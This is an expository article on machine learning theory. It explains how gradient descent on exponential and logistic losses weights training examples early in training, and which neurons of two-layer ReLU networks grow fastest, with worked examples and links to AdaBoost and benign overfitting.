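# Early training on exponential-type losses: how gradient descent weights examples and which neurons grow fastest

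## Background: classifiers, losses and gradient descent

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, a program usually finds the rule by training. It starts with a function that has adjustable numbers, called weights, measures how badly the function does on a set of labelled examples, and repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the error. Neural networks are such functions, and they often have far more weights than there are training examples. In that case, many settings of the weights classify every training example correctly, but these settings can disagree about other inputs. The early part of training, while the network's outputs are still close to zero, can affect which setting the program reaches. Mathematicians have a fairly detailed theory of this early phase, mostly for networks with two layers.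 For ReLU networks with more layers, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe the corresponding questions as widely open.

### The two-layer network

The training set consists of n examples. Example i has an input x_i, a vector of d numbers, and a label y_i, which is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a number f(x) and predicts the sign of that number. The network behind most of the exact results is

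f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x)

where w_j·x is the inner product of two vectors. The function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero, goes by the name of ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each term of the sum is a neuron. It has an incoming weight vector w_j, with as many coordinates as the input, and a single outgoing weight a_j. The incoming weights make up the first layer and the outgoing weights the second. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, study this network with labels of ±1 and train both layers. The formula has no constant term, but nothing is lost by that, since a coordinate fixed at 1 can be appended to every input.

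The norm of a neuron is the length of its incoming vector, ‖w_j‖, and its direction is w_j divided by that length. A neuron with w = (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). On the input (1, 0) the inner product is 3, so with a = 2 the neuron adds 6 to the output. On the input (−1, 0) the inner product is −3 and the neuron adds nothing. A neuron is active on an example when w_j·x_i is positive. This depends only on the neuron's direction, because changing the norm doesn't change the sign of the inner product. During training, an example has no effect on the weights of a neuron that is inactive on it, so the weights of a neuron that is inactive on every example do not change.

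*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) uses "feature" for the input vectors themselves, as statisticians often do. In discussions of feature learning, a feature is instead a direction in input space to which neurons respond, and this is the sense that matters for early training. If the labels depend on whether the first coordinate is positive, then (1, 0, …, 0) is a useful feature, and the network has learned it once some neurons point roughly in that direction and have norms large enough to affect the output.

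### Margin and loss

The margin of example i is m_i = y_i f(x_i). It is positive when the prediction is right, and its size measures how far the output is from changing sign. The exponential loss of an example is e^(−m), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The training objective is the sum of the chosen loss over all examples. Some papers use the average instead, which under gradient flow changes only the unit of time.

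The two losses are nearly equal for well-classified examples. At margin 3, the exponential loss is 0.0498 and the logistic loss is 0.0486. They differ widely for badly misclassified examples, because as the margin falls the exponential loss grows exponentially and the logistic loss only about linearly. At margin −3, they are about 20.1 and 3.05. At margin zero, where a network with tiny weights starts, they are 1 and 0.693. Both losses have an exponential tail, and the term "exponential-type loss" covers both. Neither ever reaches zero. If some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, scaling up the outgoing weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite weights minimize it.

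### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the total loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a step the other way:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t)

The number η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, which turns the rule into a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving this equation, which follows the current slope for a fixed time and then recomputes it. Theorists prefer gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. Computers can only take finite steps, so every theorem about the flow needs some argument, or at least an experiment, before it applies to actual training.

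ReLU has no derivative at z = 0 because max(0, z) has a kink there. Boursier and Flammarion allow a range of values for the derivative at the kink, so the equation can have more than one solution. Min and colleagues set the derivative there to zero.

### Implicit bias in two dimensions

Suppose a linear classifier with no hidden neurons, f(x) = w·x, is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with label +1. Every w with w_1 + 2w_2 > 0 classifies the example correctly. These vectors fill half of the plane, and scaling up any of them sends the exponential loss to zero.

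Gradient flow from w = 0 nevertheless goes to one place. The downhill direction of the loss is a positive multiple of (1, 2) wherever w happens to be, so w never leaves the ray through (1, 2). The equation has an exact solution:

w(t) = (1/5) log(1 + 5t) · (1, 2)

The margin at time t is log(1 + 5t) and the loss is 1/(1 + 5t). The norm grows forever at a decreasing rate, while the direction is fixed from the start. That direction depends on the algorithm and the starting point, because the loss alone does not determine it.

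Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without any explicit penalty in the loss. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that when there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions can label the training data correctly, and some do much better than others on new inputs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that for linear classifiers on linearly separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction, which maximizes the smallest margin on the training examples relative to the norm of the weights.

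Now keep the example and the loss, and change only how the classifier stores its weights. Let w_1 = u_1² and w_2 = u_2², and run gradient flow on u. This is about the simplest classifier with the multiplicative structure of a layered network, since each weight is a product of two (equal) factors. The chain rule gives

dw_1/dt = 4 w_1 e^(−m) and dw_2/dt = 8 w_2 e^(−m).

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, with a proportionality constant twice as large for the second weight as for the first. If both start at 0.001, w is about (0.022, 0.489) when the margin reaches 1. The direct version, started from zero, is at (0.2, 0.4) when it reaches the same margin. As training continues, the direction of w in the squared version tends to (0, 1). The two classifiers agree on the training example but disagree on some other inputs. For example, for the input (3, −1), the direct version predicts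 +1 and the squared version predicts −1.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the same pair of numbers with the square loss, where the task is to satisfy w_1 + 2w_2 = 1 exactly. Direct gradient flow from zero selects (1/5, 2/5), while the squared version selects (0, 1/2) in the limit of vanishing initialisation. These match the exponential case because, with one example, the loss only sets the speed along the path. The difference between the two answers therefore comes entirely from squaring the parameters. With several examples, the loss also affects the path, because it determines how much each example counts at each moment. Both the squaring and this weighting of examples can make one feature outgrow another, and the results look similar.

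An implicit bias isn't necessarily helpful, and Zhao warns against reading it as a guarantee of good performance on new data. In the toy case, for example, whether −1 is the right answer for (3, −1) depends on where the data came from, which we can't tell from one training example.

### Small and large initialisation

The starting point matters more in a network of neurons than it did in the toy case. Small initialisation means starting weights so small that the network's output is close to zero on every example. Neurons that start this way can change direction substantially during training, whereas neurons with a large initialisation barely move.

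Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trained a two-layer ReLU network of 20 neurons on 15 points in the plane, with the square loss. The target values came from a second network with three neurons, which set three correct directions. When the random starting weights were small, the neurons moved far and training recovered those directions. When they were large, the network also reached almost zero training loss, but each neuron moved only a little and training did not recover the directions. In a version with 100 input dimensions, 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, the error on new inputs rose with the size of the starting weights.

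Half of the neurons started as copies of the other half with the outgoing sign reversed, so the initial output was exactly zero however large the weights were. The weights themselves have to be small for neurons to move, since a near-zero initial output does not guarantee small weights.

The reason is that large weights need a much smaller relative change than small ones to change the output by the same amount. Multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by λ multiplies its output by λ². Suppose a single neuron has a one-dimensional input x = 1 and weights a = w = λ, so that its output is λ², and training has to raise this output by 1. If λ = 10, the weights must go from 10 to about 10.05, an increase of half a per cent. If λ = 0.01, they must go from 0.01 to about 1, a hundredfold increase. In more dimensions, a displacement of 0.05 can turn a vector of length 10 by no more than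 0.3 degrees. A vector that grows from length 0.01 to length 1 keeps almost no trace of its original direction unless it grows along that direction.

Chizat and colleagues call the large-scale case lazy training, in which the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The opposite case is called the rich or feature-learning regime. Their experiments with image classifiers suggest that useful networks do not train lazily. A widened version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set with ordinary training and 61.7% when forced into the lazy regime. They forced it by multiplying the network's output, not by using larger starting weights, so the result is evidence about laziness more than about initialisation.

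The relative size of the layers matters as well as the overall size of the weights. In two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU, a large mismatch between the layers tends to produce lazy training even when all the weights are small (*From Lazy to Rich*, 2024). With nonlinear neurons, a mismatch can make training either more or less lazy, according to *Get rich quick* (2024).

### Balanced neurons

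A neuron is balanced when its incoming vector and its outgoing weight have equal size, |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. Theorists like to start from balanced neurons because gradient flow keeps them balanced, and the proof takes only a few lines. For each neuron, gradient flow reads

dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j

where D_j is a sum over the examples on which the neuron is active. Each of them contributes y_i x_i, multiplied by a positive factor that comes from the slope of the loss. The square a_j² therefore changes at the rate 2a_j (w_j·D_j). The squared norm ‖w_j‖² changes at the rate 2w_j·(a_j D_j), which is the same number. The difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays constant for the whole of training, and if it starts at zero it remains there. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every neuron of a fully connected ReLU network of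 any depth and for any differentiable loss, so balance owes nothing to the exponential tail.

A balanced neuron that starts with a nonzero norm also keeps the sign of its outgoing weight, a fact that *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) derives along with the balance itself and that Min and colleagues carry over to the exponential and logistic losses. With s_j for that sign and v_j for the neuron's direction, its contribution to the output becomes

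s_j ‖w_j‖² max(0, v_j·x).

The sign never changes, so training can alter only a neuron's direction and norm. For a given direction, a neuron's effect on the output is proportional to the square of its norm. If two neurons have the same direction but one has ten times the norm, its effect is a hundred times as large.

Assuming exact balance is not very restrictive when the initial weights are small. If a neuron begins with |a| = 0.01 and ‖w‖ = 0.02, the conserved difference is −0.0003, and by the time ‖w‖ has reached 1, |a| is 0.99985. Min and colleagues say that they assume balance for technical convenience, and they ran their own experiments from small Gaussian weights without it. Gradient descent with finite steps does not conserve the difference exactly. In one step from a balanced state, a_j² − ‖w_j‖² falls by η²‖w_j‖²‖D_j‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between w_j and D_j. This drift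 is second order in the step size and disappears once the neuron lines up with D_j. For factorising a matrix into two layers, Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance stays small throughout training if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

The two factors in the equation dw_j/dt = a_j D_j correspond to the two effects that the toy example separated. The loss affects D_j by setting how much each active example counts. Layering contributes the factor a_j. For a balanced neuron, |a_j| equals the norm of w_j, so a larger neuron moves faster under the same D_j. Two neurons that are active on the same examples have exactly the same D_j but can still grow at very different speeds. To understand early training, we therefore need to find out which examples drive the first updates and which neurons respond to them most.

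## How the loss weights each example in an update

The total loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is one too. Write ℓ(m) for the loss of an example with margin m. The chain rule then gives

−∇L(θ) = Σ_i g_i ∇m_i, where g_i = −ℓ′(m_i).

The vector ∇m_i points in the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the margin of example i fastest. The number g_i is the example weight, which is distinct from the network's weights. Both exponential-type losses fall as the margin rises, so g_i is always positive and each example pushes the network towards a larger margin on itself. When these pushes conflict, the example weights determine how much each one counts in the update.

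For a linear classifier, ∇m_i is y_i x_i. In the two-layer network, each neuron's D_j is the sum of y_i x_i, weighted by the positive factor g_i, over the examples on which the neuron is active.

The example weight g_i depends on the output of the whole network, so the same g_i appears in the sum of every neuron that is active on example i. How much an example counts also depends on the length of its input and the number of times it appears in the data. For the same g_i, an input twice as long contributes a vector twice as long, and ten copies of an example contribute ten times as much as one.

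### Step length and direction

For the exponential loss, g_i = e^(−m_i), which is also the loss of example i. Dividing each example weight by the total loss gives a share p_i = e^(−m_i)/L, and the gradient factors:

−∇L = L · Σ_i p_i ∇m_i.

The shares are positive and sum to one, so the second factor is a weighted average of the vectors ∇m_i. This average alone determines the direction of the step, and the total loss scales the step's length.

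For a linear classifier on separable data, the length of the average can vary only within limits. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed that if no input is longer than 1, the norm of the gradient lies between γL and L, where γ is the smallest margin of the max-margin classifier when its weight vector has length 1. If the loss falls by a factor of a million, the steps therefore shrink by roughly the same factor. In a layered network, the vectors ∇m_i also depend on the weights. They are tiny near a small initialisation, so the first steps are short even though the loss is still high.

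Under gradient flow, the factor L affects only the speed along the path, because it multiplies every example's contribution equally. With finite steps, adjusting the step size for L can greatly speed up convergence. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) studies linear classifiers on separable data with the exponential loss. With a constant step size, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks like log n / log t after t steps. With a step size inversely proportional to the loss, which cancels L, it shrinks like log n / t.

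Dividing one share by another makes L drop out:

p_i / p_k = e^(m_k − m_i).

The ratio of two examples' shares of the weight in an update equals the ratio of their losses, and it depends only on the difference between their margins. Adding 5 to every margin divides the total loss by about 148 but leaves every share unchanged. A training step multiplies each share by e^(−Δm_i), where Δm_i is the change in that example's margin, and then rescales the shares to sum to one. For linear classifiers, Ji and Telgarsky identify this rule as mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, applied to the shares. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (2026) derives a slightly perturbed version of the rule for late training, when the model's weights are already large.

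### Equal weights at the start

When every output is zero, every margin is zero, so every example has the same weight, −ℓ′(0), which is 1 for the exponential loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss. The first step therefore goes in the same direction for both, and doubling the step size for the logistic loss makes the steps identical. Any other loss that is a smooth, decreasing function of the margin near zero also gives this direction, because the first step depends on the loss only through its slope at zero.

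When the labels are +1 and −1, the squared loss is also a function of the margin m = yf(x). The error y − f(x) equals y(1 − m), so half the squared error is (1 − m)²/2 and the example weight is 1 − m.

Once the outputs move away from zero, the example weights begin to differ. Relative to their value at margin zero, they are

- exponential: e^(−m) = 1 − m + m²/2 − …
- squared: 1 − m
- logistic: 2/(1 + e^m) = 1 − m/2 + m³/24 − …

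Under the exponential, squared and logistic losses, examples with smaller margins gain weight relative to the others. To first order, the exponential and squared losses do this identically, though the squared loss has no exponential tail and rises again beyond margin 1. The logistic loss does it half as strongly, but doubling the margin in that loss removes the difference. In *Additive Logistic Regression*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) use this doubled version, log(1 + e^(−2m)), and note that up to a constant it agrees with the exponential loss to second order around zero. In *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, Buzas (2023) shows more generally that for a large class of losses, the gradient contribution of an example is the logistic one multiplied by an even function. For the exponential loss, with the margin again doubled in the logistic loss,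 that function is cosh(m). Since cosh(m) is about 1 + m²/2 for small m, the two sets of weights agree to first order.

At margin 0.1, the relative weights are 0.905 (exponential), 0.900 (squared) and 0.950 (logistic). At margin 1, they are 0.37, 0 and 0.54. Behaviour specific to exponential tails can therefore appear only once margins differ by around 1 rather than 0.1. If poorly fitted examples gain influence while all outputs are still small, this is not evidence that the tail is having an effect, because the squared loss would produce the same result.

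In a network with small initialisation, the example weights stay nearly equal for many steps. A balanced neuron of norm 0.01 adds at most 0.0001 to the output on an input of length 1. A hundred such neurons add at most 0.01, so no two margins differ by more than 0.02, and under the exponential loss no example has more than about 2% more weight than another. Because the loss weights all examples almost equally at this stage, any large differences in how fast neurons grow must come from the data and the multiplication of layers.

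### Two steps by hand

Take a linear classifier f(x) = w·x that starts at w = 0, and three examples:

- A: input (2, 1), label +1, so yx = (2, 1)
- B: input (−2, 0), label −1, so yx = (2, 0)
- C: input (−1, 2), label +1, so yx = (−1, 2)

With the exponential loss, all three example weights are 1 at the start. The weighted sum is (2, 1) + (2, 0) + (−1, 2) = (3, 3). A step size of 0.2 moves w to (0.6, 0.6), and the margins become 1.8 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.6 for C. The classifier already gets all three right, but C has the smallest margin because its first coordinate has the opposite sign from the other two.

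The second step uses the new example weights, which are e^(−1.8) = 0.165, e^(−1.2) = 0.301 and e^(−0.6) = 0.549. Their sum, 1.015, is the new total loss. As shares they are 16%, 30% and 54%, so C now counts 3.3 times as much as A, which is e^(1.2). The weighted sum is

0.165 · (2, 1) + 0.301 · (2, 0) + 0.549 · (−1, 2) = (0.384, 1.263)

and w moves to (0.677, 0.853). The first step pointed 45 degrees above the horizontal axis and the second points 73 degrees above it, much closer to the direction that C alone would choose.

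The second step is also shorter than the first, by a factor of 3.2. Almost all of this reduction comes from the total loss, which fell from 3 to 1.015. The length of the weighted average of the yx vectors fell only from 1.41 to 1.30, and for these examples it can never fall below 1.11.

After the second step, the margins are 2.21, 1.35 and 1.03. C's share has dropped to 49%, while B's has risen to 36%, because the mostly vertical step raised B's margin only a little. The weights keep shifting towards whichever example's margin has grown least in the latest steps.

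We now repeat the calculation with the other losses, using a step size of 0.4 for the logistic loss so that the first step is the same for all three.

| Example | Margin after step 1 | Exponential weight | Logistic weight | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.165 | 0.142 | −0.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.231 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.549 | 0.354 | 0.4 |

The second logistic step points 65 degrees above the axis instead of 73. With the squared loss, the weights of A and B are negative because their margins exceed 1, so these examples push towards smaller margins. The weighted sum is (−2.4, 0), so the second step goes straight back along the first coordinate. Friedman and colleagues describe such examples as "too correct". In their experience, fitting by squared error works quite well but does worse than losses that always decrease with the margin, and they believe the push towards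 smaller margins is the reason.

With steps a tenth as long, these differences nearly vanish. The margins after the first step are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. The second step points at 47.4 degrees for the exponential loss, 47.7 for the squared loss and 46.2 for the logistic loss. The step turns by about the same amount under the exponential and squared losses, and by about half as much under the logistic loss, as the first-order expansion predicts.

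### Badly misclassified examples

At larger margins the losses separate. The next table gives example weights relative to the weight at margin zero.

| Margin | Exponential | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 403 | 2.00 | 7 |
| −3 | 20.1 | 1.91 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.095 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | −5 |

When two examples' margins differ by 3, the exponential loss always gives the one with the lower margin 20.1 times the weight of the other. Under the logistic loss, the ratio depends on where the two margins lie. It is 1.9 for margins of −3 and 0, 10.5 for margins of 0 and 3, and 19.2 for margins of 3 and 6. The two losses therefore give nearly the same ratios among well-classified examples. This agreement matters late in training, when the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient.

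Under the logistic loss, 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and the example weight, 1/(1 + e^m), is the probability that it assigns to the wrong one. The weight starts at 1/2 and, because it is a probability, can't exceed 1, so it can at most double however badly the network misclassifies the example. Collins, Schapire and Singer, in *Logistic Regression, AdaBoost and Bregman Distances*, note that this bound may be a practical advantage over the exponential loss, whose example weights can become extremely large.

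The difference between the exponential and logistic losses matters most for wrong labels. Suppose a classifier has margin 5 on each of 1,000 correctly labelled examples, and one more example of the same kind has the wrong label, so its margin is −5. Under the exponential loss, the mislabelled example has a weight of 148 and the other thousand together have 6.7, so the mislabelled example accounts for 96% of the total weight. Under the logistic loss, it accounts for 13%.

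The logistic loss caps the weight of each example, which reduces the effect of wrong labels but does not eliminate it. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives a small counterexample for the exponential loss. Three points on a line, at 5, 10 and 11, have labels −1, −1 and +1, and the classifier is the sign of x + b, so only the threshold −b is adjustable. With clean labels, the threshold that minimizes the loss is 10.50, which classifies all three points correctly. If each label is wrong with probability 0.3, the threshold that minimizes the expected loss moves to 8.31, which misclassifies the point at 10. With the logistic loss, the threshold moves much less, from 10.51 to 9.86, but still misclassifies that point.

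Evidence from larger problems is mixed. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) argues that the smaller weights on mislabelled examples make LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, much more robust than AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss. It also cites a proof by Long and Servedio that random label noise can defeat any boosting algorithm with a convex loss, including both of these. In *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund corrupted the labels of synthetic and real data sets at several rates and found no significant difference between AdaBoost and LogitBoost. Two algorithms with non-convex losses did significantly better than both. These are boosting experiments, so they don't settle how much the ceiling helps a neural network.

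### The link to AdaBoost

Weighting examples by e^(−margin) predates the theory of implicit bias. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, builds an accurate classifier by adding up many weak ones, each of which may be only slightly better than guessing. As *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* (Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire, 2011) describes it, the procedure starts with equal weights on all examples. In each round, it picks the weak classifier h whose predictions have the largest (in absolute value) weighted correlation r with the labels, and adds h to the sum with coefficient α = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). It then multiplies the weight of each example by e^(−α y h(x)) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

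With ten examples and a first weak classifier that gets eight of them right, r is 0.6 and α is 0.693. The update halves the weight of the eight correct examples and doubles that of the two mistakes. After rescaling, each correct example has a weight of 0.0625 and each mistake 0.25, so the two mistakes together have half of the total. Friedman and colleagues show that the latest weak classifier always does exactly as well as a coin toss under the new weights.

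Multiplying out AdaBoost's updates over many rounds gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−m), where m is its margin under the sum so far. These weights are the shares p_i. As Mukherjee and colleagues explain, AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Each round, it changes only the coefficient along which the loss falls most steeply, whereas gradient descent changes all the coefficients at once. *AdaBoost and Forward Stagewise Regression are First-Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2013) obtains the same weights from the gradient of log L, which is the gradient of L divided by L.

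*The perils of being unhinged* (2021) examines boosting with a loss that is linear in the margin, so its slope is constant and all examples keep equal weight. If coordinate descent on this loss starts from zero, and one feature has the largest total correlation with the labels, it chooses that feature in every round. A loss with curvature behaves in almost the same way while the outputs are near zero, and coordinate descent chooses other features only once the margins have spread far enough to change the weights.

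## When the loss ratio between examples stays bounded

Examples start with equal weights, which spread apart as the margins do. How far they can spread depends on the inputs. In the earlier example of 1,001 inputs of the same kind, the single mislabeled example had 96% of the total weight under the exponential loss. If the inputs are almost orthogonal to one another, the ratio between any two examples' weights stays below a constant throughout training. Gradient descent can then fit wrong labels with little harm to the model's predictions on new inputs.

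### Three small data sets

Take a linear classifier f(x) = w·x and run gradient flow from w = 0 on the average exponential loss of n examples. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, a push on one example leaves all the other margins unchanged, so each margin has its own equation:

dm_i/dt = (‖x_i‖²/n) e^(−m_i), which gives e^(m_i) = 1 + ‖x_i‖² t/n.

The weight of example i relative to example k is e^(m_k − m_i). It starts at 1 and tends to ‖x_k‖²/‖x_i‖². With inputs of length 1 and 2, the shorter one ends up with four times the weight. Both margins grow forever, roughly like log t, but the gap between them never exceeds log 4, about 1.39. For the logistic loss, each margin satisfies m_i + e^(m_i) = 1 + ‖x_i‖² t/n, and the weight ratio has the same limit.

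Repetition has a similar effect to length. Suppose the data contain ten copies of one unit vector and a single unit vector orthogonal to it. All ten copies contribute to the growth of their shared margin, so e^m is 1 + 10t/11 for each copy and 1 + t/11 for the single example. The single example's weight relative to one copy therefore tends to 10, and its weight approaches the total weight of the ten copies.

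The loss ratio grows without bound if the inputs 1 and 2 lie on the same line and both have label +1. Their margins are w and 2w, so any update that raises the smaller margin raises the larger one by twice as much, and the gap between them widens. The ratio is e^w, which grows roughly like t/2.

| Time t | Orthogonal, lengths 1 and 2 | Ten copies and one orthogonal example | Same direction, lengths 1 and 2 |
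|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 511 |

### Noisy data in high dimensions

Real inputs are rarely orthogonal, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two independent vectors with d standard Gaussian coordinates have squared lengths of about d and an inner product of typical size √d. For d = 1,000,000, the squared lengths are about 1,000,000 and the inner product has a typical size of 1,000.

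Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, used this near-orthogonality to control the weight ratio on noisy data. In their model, the clean label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = ỹμ + ξ, where μ is the signal and ξ is noise. Up to a rotation, the noise has d independent coordinates with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The two classes therefore form clouds centred at μ and −μ. An adversary who sees the inputs may then flip labels, as long as the overall proportion of wrong labels is at most ρ.

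The theorem requires far more dimensions than examples:

d ≥ C max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)).

The result assumes that the signal satisfies ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) and that ρ ≤ 1/C, where C is a large constant and δ is the probability of an unlucky draw of the data. Gradient descent from zero on the exponential loss, with small enough steps, then keeps the weight ratio of every pair of examples below 4C_1² at all times. Every input's squared length lies between d/C_1 and C_1 d, so a larger C_1 allows more unequal inputs.

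Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended the bound to two-layer networks and the logistic loss. Their data model is nearly the same, with an extra condition on the shape of the noise distribution that Gaussian noise satisfies. The network can have any number M of neurons. Each outgoing weight is 1/√M or −1/√M at random and stays fixed, so only the first layer trains. Instead of ReLU, the neurons use a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope lies between some γ > 0 and 1 everywhere, so that no neuron is ever completely inactive. (In this section γ is a slope, not a margin.) The step size is at most of order 1/d², and the initial weights are small even compared with the step size. With high probability, every pair of examples then satisfies, at every step,

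g_i/g_k ≤ 16 C_1²/γ².

The factor C_1² accounts for unequal input lengths and 1/γ² for unequal slopes, while the 16 comes from factors of two in the proof. For C_1 = 4 and γ = 1/2, the bound is 1,024, which is loose but does not grow with n, d or the number of steps. The proof also shows that, for these values, no two margins ever differ by more than log 512, about 6.2, even though all margins grow without limit.

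### Why a large ratio shrinks

The linear case contains most of the idea. Let A = g_1/g_2 be the weight ratio of two examples under the exponential loss, and write z_i = y_i x_i. One step of size η on the summed loss raises m_i by η Σ_j g_j z_j·z_i. The term with j = i is η g_i‖x_i‖², the effect of the example on its own margin. The remaining terms are cross terms, the effects of other examples. Since A = e^(m_2 − m_1), one step gives

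A_new = A · exp(−η g_2 (A‖x_1‖² − ‖x_2‖²)) · exp(cross terms).

Once A exceeds ‖x_2‖²/‖x_1‖², the exponent in the first exponential is negative, which shrinks the ratio. This happens because the example with the larger weight gets the larger increase in margin. With orthogonal inputs there are no cross terms, and the ratio settles at exactly ‖x_2‖²/‖x_1‖².

Cross terms could push the ratio back up. If the inner product between any two different inputs is at most B in absolute value, the cross terms add at most 2ηB Σ_j g_j to the exponent. To limit this sum, Chatterji and Long assume that the bound they are proving holds at the current step. If all ratios are below 4C_1², then each g_j is at most 4C_1² g_2, so the cross terms add at most 8C_1² ηBn g_2. The self-correction and this limit on the cross terms both contain the factor η g_2, so they shrink in the same proportion as the losses fall,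 and the argument works late in training as well as early.

If the ratio A is above 2C_1², then A‖x_1‖² − ‖x_2‖² is at least C_1 d, and A can't rise if d ≥ 8C_1 Bn. If A is at most 2C_1², a sufficiently small step multiplies it by no more than e^(1/8), about 1.13, which leaves it below 4C_1². Since A starts at 1, it stays below 4C_1² by induction.

The inequality d ≥ 8C_1 Bn also explains the dimension requirement. In the data model, B is of order ‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ)), where the first term comes from the shared signal and the second from chance overlaps in the noise. The inequality therefore requires d to be much larger than both n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ). With 100 examples in 1,000,000 dimensions, 99 chance overlaps of size 1,000 add up to at most 99,000, about a tenth of a typical squared length. In 10,000 dimensions, the overlaps have size 100 and can add up to 9,900, nearly the typical squared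 length of about 10,000.

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign, but random overlaps mostly cancel. Chatterji and Long suspect that the n² log(n/δ) requirement can be improved and identify this part of the proof as the bottleneck.

### From the linear classifier to the network

In the network, the gradient ∇f(x_i) takes the place of the input x_i. Because the outgoing weights are all ±1/√M,

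∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_k) = (x_i·x_k) · s_ik,

where s_ik is the average, over all neurons, of the slope on x_i times the slope on x_k. This average lies between γ² and 1, wherever training has moved the weights. Nearly orthogonal inputs therefore always have nearly orthogonal gradients. The squared length of each gradient lies between γ²d/C_1 and C_1 d, and dividing the larger limit by the smaller gives C_1²/γ².

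The argument does not rely on lazy training, in which the network stays near its starting point. In fact, Frei and colleagues show that the first step changes the first-layer weights by at least γ‖μ‖/C times their initial norm. Because the activation function is curved, a finite step also adds an error term to each margin, but the step size is small enough to keep this term negligible.

The logistic loss causes more trouble. Let A still stand for the exponential ratio e^(m_2 − m_1), but let g_1 and g_2 now be logistic weights. On the average loss, the recursion becomes

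A_new ≤ A · exp(−(ηγ²d g_2/(C_1 n)) · (g_1/g_2 − C_1²/γ²)) · exp(cross terms).

The self-correcting term now depends on the logistic ratio g_1/g_2, but the recursion updates the exponential ratio A, so the proof has to convert between them. The ratio g_1/g_2 is always at most the larger of 2 and 2A. In the other direction, A is at most 2g_1/g_2 only if both margins are positive. If both examples are badly misclassified, their logistic weights are both close to the maximum of 1, so a large A would not affect the self-correcting term.

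The proof requires every training example to be classified correctly from early on, and the assumptions ensure this after one step. At the start, all outputs are at most 1 in absolute value, so the examples' logistic weights differ by a factor of at most 4. Each example's effect on its own margin then outweighs the combined effect of the other examples, and every margin rises. The network's initial weights are so small compared with the step size that this rise exceeds any initial output of the wrong sign. With steps of order 1/d², the resulting margins are positive but at most of order 1/(nd), so the example weights are still almost exactly equal.

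The induction shows that, from step one onwards, all training margins are positive and A is at most 8C_1²/γ² for every pair of examples. A bounded ratio implies that every margin rises at the next step, by the same comparison of each example's own effect with the cross terms. The margins therefore stay positive, and the conversion between A and the logistic ratio stays valid. If the logistic ratio is at most 2C_1²/γ², then A is at most 4C_1²/γ², and one step can increase it only slightly. If the logistic ratio is larger, A does not rise. Converting back to logistic weights adds another factor of 2, so the logistic ratio is at most 16C_1²/γ².

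### Fitting wrong labels and still predicting well

In benign overfitting, a classifier fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. The loss-ratio bound helps explain this because it limits the influence of the wrong labels.

In the linear case, μ·w measures how far w has moved in the direction of μ. With high probability, in a step of unit size, each clean example adds at least ½‖μ‖² times its weight to μ·w, and each mislabelled example subtracts at most 3/2 ‖μ‖² times its weight. If the mislabelled examples have a share S of the total weight, the net change is at least ‖μ‖² (½ − 2S) times the total weight, which is positive when S is below a quarter. With 5% wrong labels and a weight ratio of at most 4, S is at most about 17%. With a ratio of 20, S could reach 51%, and this bound would no longer guarantee that μ·w increases.

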